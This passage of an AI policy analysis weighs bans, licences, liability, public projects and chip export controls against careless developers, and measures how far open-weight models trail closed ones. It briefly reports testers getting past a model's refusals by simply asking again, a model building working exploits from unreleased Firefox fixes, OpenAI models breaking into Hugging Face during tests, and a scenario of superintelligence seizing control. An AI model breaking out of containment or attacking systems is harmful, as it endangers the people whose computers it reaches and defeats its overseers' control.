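Supporters of a ban think regulating companies one at a time is a mistake. In the ten-developer example, suppose a perfect licensing system made the careless developer as safe as the other nine. The chance of at least one disaster over the period would still be about 10%. Few people would accept that risk from an industry they could close. And if nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, no company could honestly qualify for a licence to build one. Weil does not propose a ban, but agrees that no rules short of a worldwide ban on models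 above some level of ability could guarantee safety.

Aguirre would prohibit only AI that combines great autonomy, generality and intelligence. Narrower tools and systems under close human supervision could keep improving, and he thinks they could provide most of what people want from AI, including new medicines. Developers of less dangerous systems would have some protection from strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban would end once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe. It is unclear who would decide whether they agreed, so the ban could become permanent, or a government might lift it as soon as its own project was ready.

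A ban on superintelligence requires less judgement than a licence in one respect, because officials do not have to decide whether a company's precautions are good enough. But officials cannot observe superintelligence before somebody has built it, so the law would need a measurable substitute, such as the computing power a developer uses.

A poorly enforced ban would do little good. If the nine careful developers obeyed and the careless one continued in secret, the chance of disaster would fall only from 54% to 50%. The careless developer would also have no competitors left, which would make cheating more profitable. A ban therefore burdens careful developers more than any other tool does, and it depends more on catching the careless ones.

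A less drastic option than a ban is to slow every developer down. In June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation with the power to slow frontier development while safety research catches up (The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*). This would preserve more of AI's benefits than a ban but need much the same enforcement.

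### One public project

Nationalisation would end the race between companies by putting their work under a single authority. Some people want an American project like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Others prefer a joint project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, through which many countries shared communications satellites.

A single national project could be much safer than ten companies, because it would not have to race domestic rivals. If each developer had a 1% risk of causing a disaster, the total risk would be 1% with one project and about 10% with ten companies. But if the single project were careless, there would be no careful competitor to warn people or prepare defences. The Pentagon's preference for speed over alignment is a bad sign for a project that the military might control. A national project could also provoke other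 countries to speed up their own.

According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), AGI could rapidly improve itself into superintelligence, which might automate most of the economy, build an army and disarm rival powers without bloodshed. Whoever controlled the project that built it would then control the world unless somebody stopped them quickly. Forethought does not know how likely such fast and concentrated progress is, but thinks nobody can rule it out.

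Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in that position, because its government can watch it and take it over by force. A government's own project has no such check, although other countries might threaten it. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a strong objection to a project run by one government. Forethought still prefers government control to private control, because an AGI company could make its chief executive a dictator, and because a government would probably seize the company anyway, in haste. Forethought would give control to a coalition of democracies, with fixed voting shares and an agreement to renegotiate after some years. If one member became authoritarian, the others could resist. These are tentative conclusions about a single scenario, and Forethought does not claim that such a project would be best overall.

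In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping development in private companies but spreading their ownership widely. People and governments around the world could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, and placing data centres in several countries would help deter it from breaking that promise. The government could still ban dangerous products or halt development until a company met safety standards.

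Bostrom argues that rival countries would have less reason to race if they owned part of the leading company. An American national project would exclude about 96% of the world's people. It might not even be accountable to Americans. Even the vice president, Harry Truman, did not know about the Manhattan Project until he became president. Bostrom's plan is also close to how the industry already works, so governments could adopt it quickly. But share ownership is very unequal, and investors who want profits may not choose safety. If several companies remained, one could build whatever another refused to. Bostrom leaves the safety rules to governments, so his plan mostly addresses the concentration of power and would restrain a careless developer only as much as those rules did.

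### Comparing the tools

A licence covering internal use is probably the strongest tool, short of a ban, for dealing with a developer that would rather not comply. Strict liability and insurance add pressure where regulators do not know which precautions to require. A public project makes sense mainly if one trusts governments to be more careful than the companies they replace.

| Tool | What the state needs to know | Speed | Cost to careful developers | Effect on careless developers |
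|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for release | How dangerous a finished model is | Needs a new law, then weeks or months per model | Delay and paperwork | Strong for products, none for internal models |
| Licence for training and internal use | Who is training large models and how dangerous they are | Needs a new law and expert inspectors | Slower research and less secrecy | Strong if the regulator finds the project |
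| Negligence | Who caused the harm and what reasonable care was | In force now, but cases take years | Low | Weak where the whole industry is lax |
| Strict liability with punitive damages | Who caused the harm and how likely a catastrophe was | Companies could respond before the first case | Rises with the risk they take | Strong for rich companies if near misses are common, weak for start-ups |
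| Compulsory insurance | How much cover to require | Cover in the billions perhaps by 2030 | Premiums, or no available policy | Strong if insurers inspect and captives are illegal |
| Ban on superintelligence for now | Who is training what, everywhere | Fast to announce, slow to enforce | Very high | Complete if enforced, otherwise it removes their rivals |
| National project | How to build AI safely | Slow, or fast and disorderly | Loss of their independence | Replaces them, but may be careless itself |
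| Joint project of several countries | How to build AI safely, and how to share control | Probably the slowest | Loss of their independence | Replaces them in member countries only |
| Widely held companies under government rules | Whatever the rules require | Fast, since it resembles the present system | Low, apart from the rules | Depends on the rules |

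## Whether rules can reach developers who do not want to comply

A licence or a fine works only on a developer that the state can find, give orders to and punish. Some of the least willing developers are much harder to reach than others. For an American government, the position is roughly this:

| Developer | What gives the government a hold | Where the hold ends |
|---|---|---|
| Large American company that resists | Data centres, bank accounts, staff and customers in the country | Work it keeps secret |
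| Company that moves abroad | American customers, new chips, staff who are American citizens | Chips it already has and products it sells elsewhere |
| Foreign developer | Chips, rented computing power, American customers | Training at home on home-made or smuggled chips |
| Small group that alters an open-weight model | Criminal law, and rented computing power if the model is very large | Nearly everything it does on its own machines |

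Large domestic companies are the easiest to regulate. xAI could fight a fine in court for years, but it cannot hide its Memphis data centres. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models in June, Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The main obstacles to regulating such companies are gaps in the law and officials' reluctance to use it.

### Moving abroad

Askell and colleagues thought in 2019 that AI companies could relocate fairly easily. This is probably less true of today's leading companies, which depend on enormous data centres they cannot move. Companies that left a country would also still be subject to its laws if they kept selling there. The EU's AI Act already applies to American companies that sell in Europe, and an American law could similarly apply to a developer in Singapore that sells in the United States.

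Washington could also withhold chips. A Commerce Department rule released on 16 November 2026 requires an export licence for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A developer that moved its head office from California to Singapore would lose that exemption. Restrictions on staff have a precedent too. Since 2022, Americans have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips.

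These holds are weaker on a start-up that rents its chips and has few customers, since it could move within weeks. They also do little to constrain a company that already has enough chips in a tolerant country and wants a model only for its own use. But most of the companies that can leave easily cannot afford to train a frontier model.

### Why governments can count chips

Nobody can count the copies of a program, but AI chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that wanted to find every large training run could proceed like this:

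1. The law sets a threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the American state laws, above which a developer must follow safety rules.
2. Chip companies record their buyers, and some buyers need a licence.
3. Developers without enough chips rent them from cloud providers, which check who the customer is, who owns it and how much computing power it uses.
4. Inspectors visit data centres to confirm that the chips are where the records put them.
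5. A provider that serves an unlicensed customer loses its own supply of chips.

The number of operations in a training run is C = N × r × t, where N is the number of chips, r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and t is the time in seconds. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. A developer would need about 29,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That many chips are difficult to hide because they fill a large building and use as much electricity as a small city.

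American export controls already include most of these steps, although their purpose is to hold back China and a few other countries. The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives restricted customers more computing power than about 750 H100s. Restricted customers are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or one of 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a Malaysian subsidiary, and data centres must check who owns or controls their customers.

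A customer with 750 H100s would need over ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is low enough to catch any serious attempt to train a frontier model. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. A company could rent 700 chips in each of 40 unconnected data centres and run many small experiments. Training one large model that way would be much harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

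These controls sort customers by nationality, not by how careful they are. Moonshot, which removed material on cyberattacks from a model's training, needs a licence that a reckless American company does not. To use chip controls as safety policy, the US government would have to require a safety licence from every buyer, including American companies.

### What export controls have achieved

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. President Biden's plan to require licences for such chips worldwide never took effect. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that this left Chinese companies free to rent restricted chips in places like Singapore until last month.

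The controls have kept China short of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the country has access to about an eighth of the world's supply. China also has trouble making the chips it cannot buy. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

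Yet China's best models are only months behind. Scarcity has pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. So far, the controls seem to have limited the amount of AI China can run more than the quality of its best models.

Closing the rental gap could change that. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access supplies about 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggling another 22% (Mint, *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*). Data centres that already rent a lot of restricted computing power to Chinese companies have until February to obtain a licence or drop those customers. The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, which provides infrastructure to Alibaba, abandoned a $49 million land deal. *Chip-Exportkontrollen*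 (2026) cites an ABC News report that several Chinese laboratories are stretching the time between releases from six months to a year or more. It is too early to know whether the intervals will become that long.

The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use. This is a significant weakness because Alibaba and ByteDance run such systems and also build advanced models, so inspectors will have to work out whether a rented chip is being used for recommendations or for advanced models.

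Washington's choices about chip exports may matter as much as evasion of its controls. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. That is almost twice as many as Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025 combined. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the H200, the best chip China is allowed to buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the lack of sales to few Chinese orders, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

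### Smuggling and cheaper training

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer. According to Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), they had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth went on to China. When an American official came to check the servers, the smugglers showed him dummies with stickers peeled off the real ones, according to the indictment. One defendant has pleaded not guilty.

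Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many AI chips smugglers have brought into China. The first adds up known cases and scales up the result, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each sells. The combined estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

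At the price per unit of computing power that Epoch AI uses for the Super Micro case, $510 million buys the equivalent of about 29,000 H100s. If one buyer had received all the servers, it would have had enough computing power to complete a training run at the American threshold in 100 days. The servers passed through several brokers, so they probably did not all reach one buyer, but even a small amount of leakage could equip one developer.

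Enforcement has been thin. Only eight American export-control officers worked abroad last year, and one covered all of Southeast Asia. Mint reports that there should be 20 by the end of December and perhaps 65 a year later. Other governments also help. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but it opposed a bill to make such checks compulsory. Requiring them seems worthwhile, since a false sticker would no longer fool an inspector.

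As training becomes more efficient, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, a problem that better enforcement would not solve. Moonshot says that design changes made its Kimi K3 model about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. With a gain of that size, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take 4 × 10²⁵, and its developer would fall below the threshold in the American laws. Leading developers also benefit from such improvements and usually use the savings to train stronger models, so a fixed threshold can still cover the most advanced models. But it gradually stops covering models as capable as last year's, which may still be dangerous.

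A developer can also save computing power through *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a better one. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi says he thinks that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Claude, but that this falls far short of fully explaining K3's quality. Leading companies can close the accounts of customers they catch doing this.

### How far behind the open models are

The distance between open-weight and closed models depends on what one measures:

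| Measurement | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Hacking, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure is for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a gap in hacking ability of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models might take longer to match the latest jump by closed ones. Well-known tests may also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those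 with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions.

If a rule binds only the leading developers, its protection lasts roughly as long as their lead, which for hacking would be six or seven months. The open models' own safeguards barely hindered AISI's testers. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. Defenders can use the six or seven months to repair their software, but repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

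A rule that slowed the leaders could change the gap between them and their followers. If the leaders paused for six months while followers three months behind carried on as before, the followers would catch up halfway through the pause and be ahead for the rest of it. But the followers would also slow down to the extent that they depend on distillation and copied research.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, governments have little control over the people who modify the model. Hardware is a partial obstacle, because the largest open models are too big for most people to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that a recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips. A criminal group could rent that many and stay far below a limit of 750 H100s. Smaller models also catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that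 models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier models from at most a year earlier.

The best time to act is before a model's weights are published, while a single company still holds them. Most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so the Chinese government has the most power over their developers.

### Rules inside China

China regulates its own AI developers. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI have applied to companies that offer chatbots, image generators and similar services to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, these requirements work much like a licence. Officials can order a company to suspend its service, and can have foreign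 services blocked if they break the rules. Since September 2025, providers must also label AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

These rules are stricter than American law in some respects. The technical standard behind the assessments lists 31 risks and requires companies to keep at least 2,000 test questions. When testers draw 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

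But most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot might say, such as political content the government forbids, discrimination or breaches of privacy. The measures also exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer their AI to the Chinese public, so they don't cover models for internal use and may not cover a laboratory that publishes weights for foreigners to download. Z.ai serves customers under these rules, yet its GLM-5.2 model refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. China has shown that it can make its developers obey, but it has not yet used that power much against the dangers that worry people in Washington.

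### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their published texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither text makes clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to reveal.

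In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States does not yet have a national reporting requirement, because Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. Passing a domestic reporting law would therefore also make the channel with China more useful.

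Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

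The November understanding between Trump and Xi covers military AI and does not bind developers. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Still, Xi has said publicly that he wants some limits, while those who oppose American rules because China would race ahead usually assume that Beijing will accept none. A useful next step would be for both governments to test the strongest open-weight models for hacking and biological skills before their developers release them.

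### Whether partial reach is enough

Some people conclude that rules are pointless because they will bind careful companies but not the dangerous ones. Others reply that so few developers can build the most advanced AI that binding most of them removes most of the risk.

An example with invented numbers helps show which assumptions each side's argument depends on. Suppose that over ten years the resisting American company has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the company that moves abroad 5%, the foreign developer 15%, and small groups with altered models 10%. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 42%. An American law that cut the risk from the first two companies to 1% each would lower the total to 25%. If China also cut the risk from its own developer to 1%, the total would fall to 13%.

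So a law with gaps can be well worth having, but in this example American action alone removes less than half of the risk. The law would do net harm only if it raised the foreign developer's risk from 15% to more than 34%, for instance by letting it take the lead. An increase that large seems unlikely from a rule about testing or containment, and more plausible from a long pause that China did not join.

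Gaps also matter more for some dangers than for others. A law against misuse becomes much less effective once anybody can download a model with the same abilities, which may take only three to seven months. No American rule can now remove GLM-5.3, for example, from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it. Loss of control over a new and more capable system can begin only where somebody has built one, which still takes tens of thousands of chips. An American rule on containing models during tests could have applied to OpenAI before its models broke into Hugging Face.
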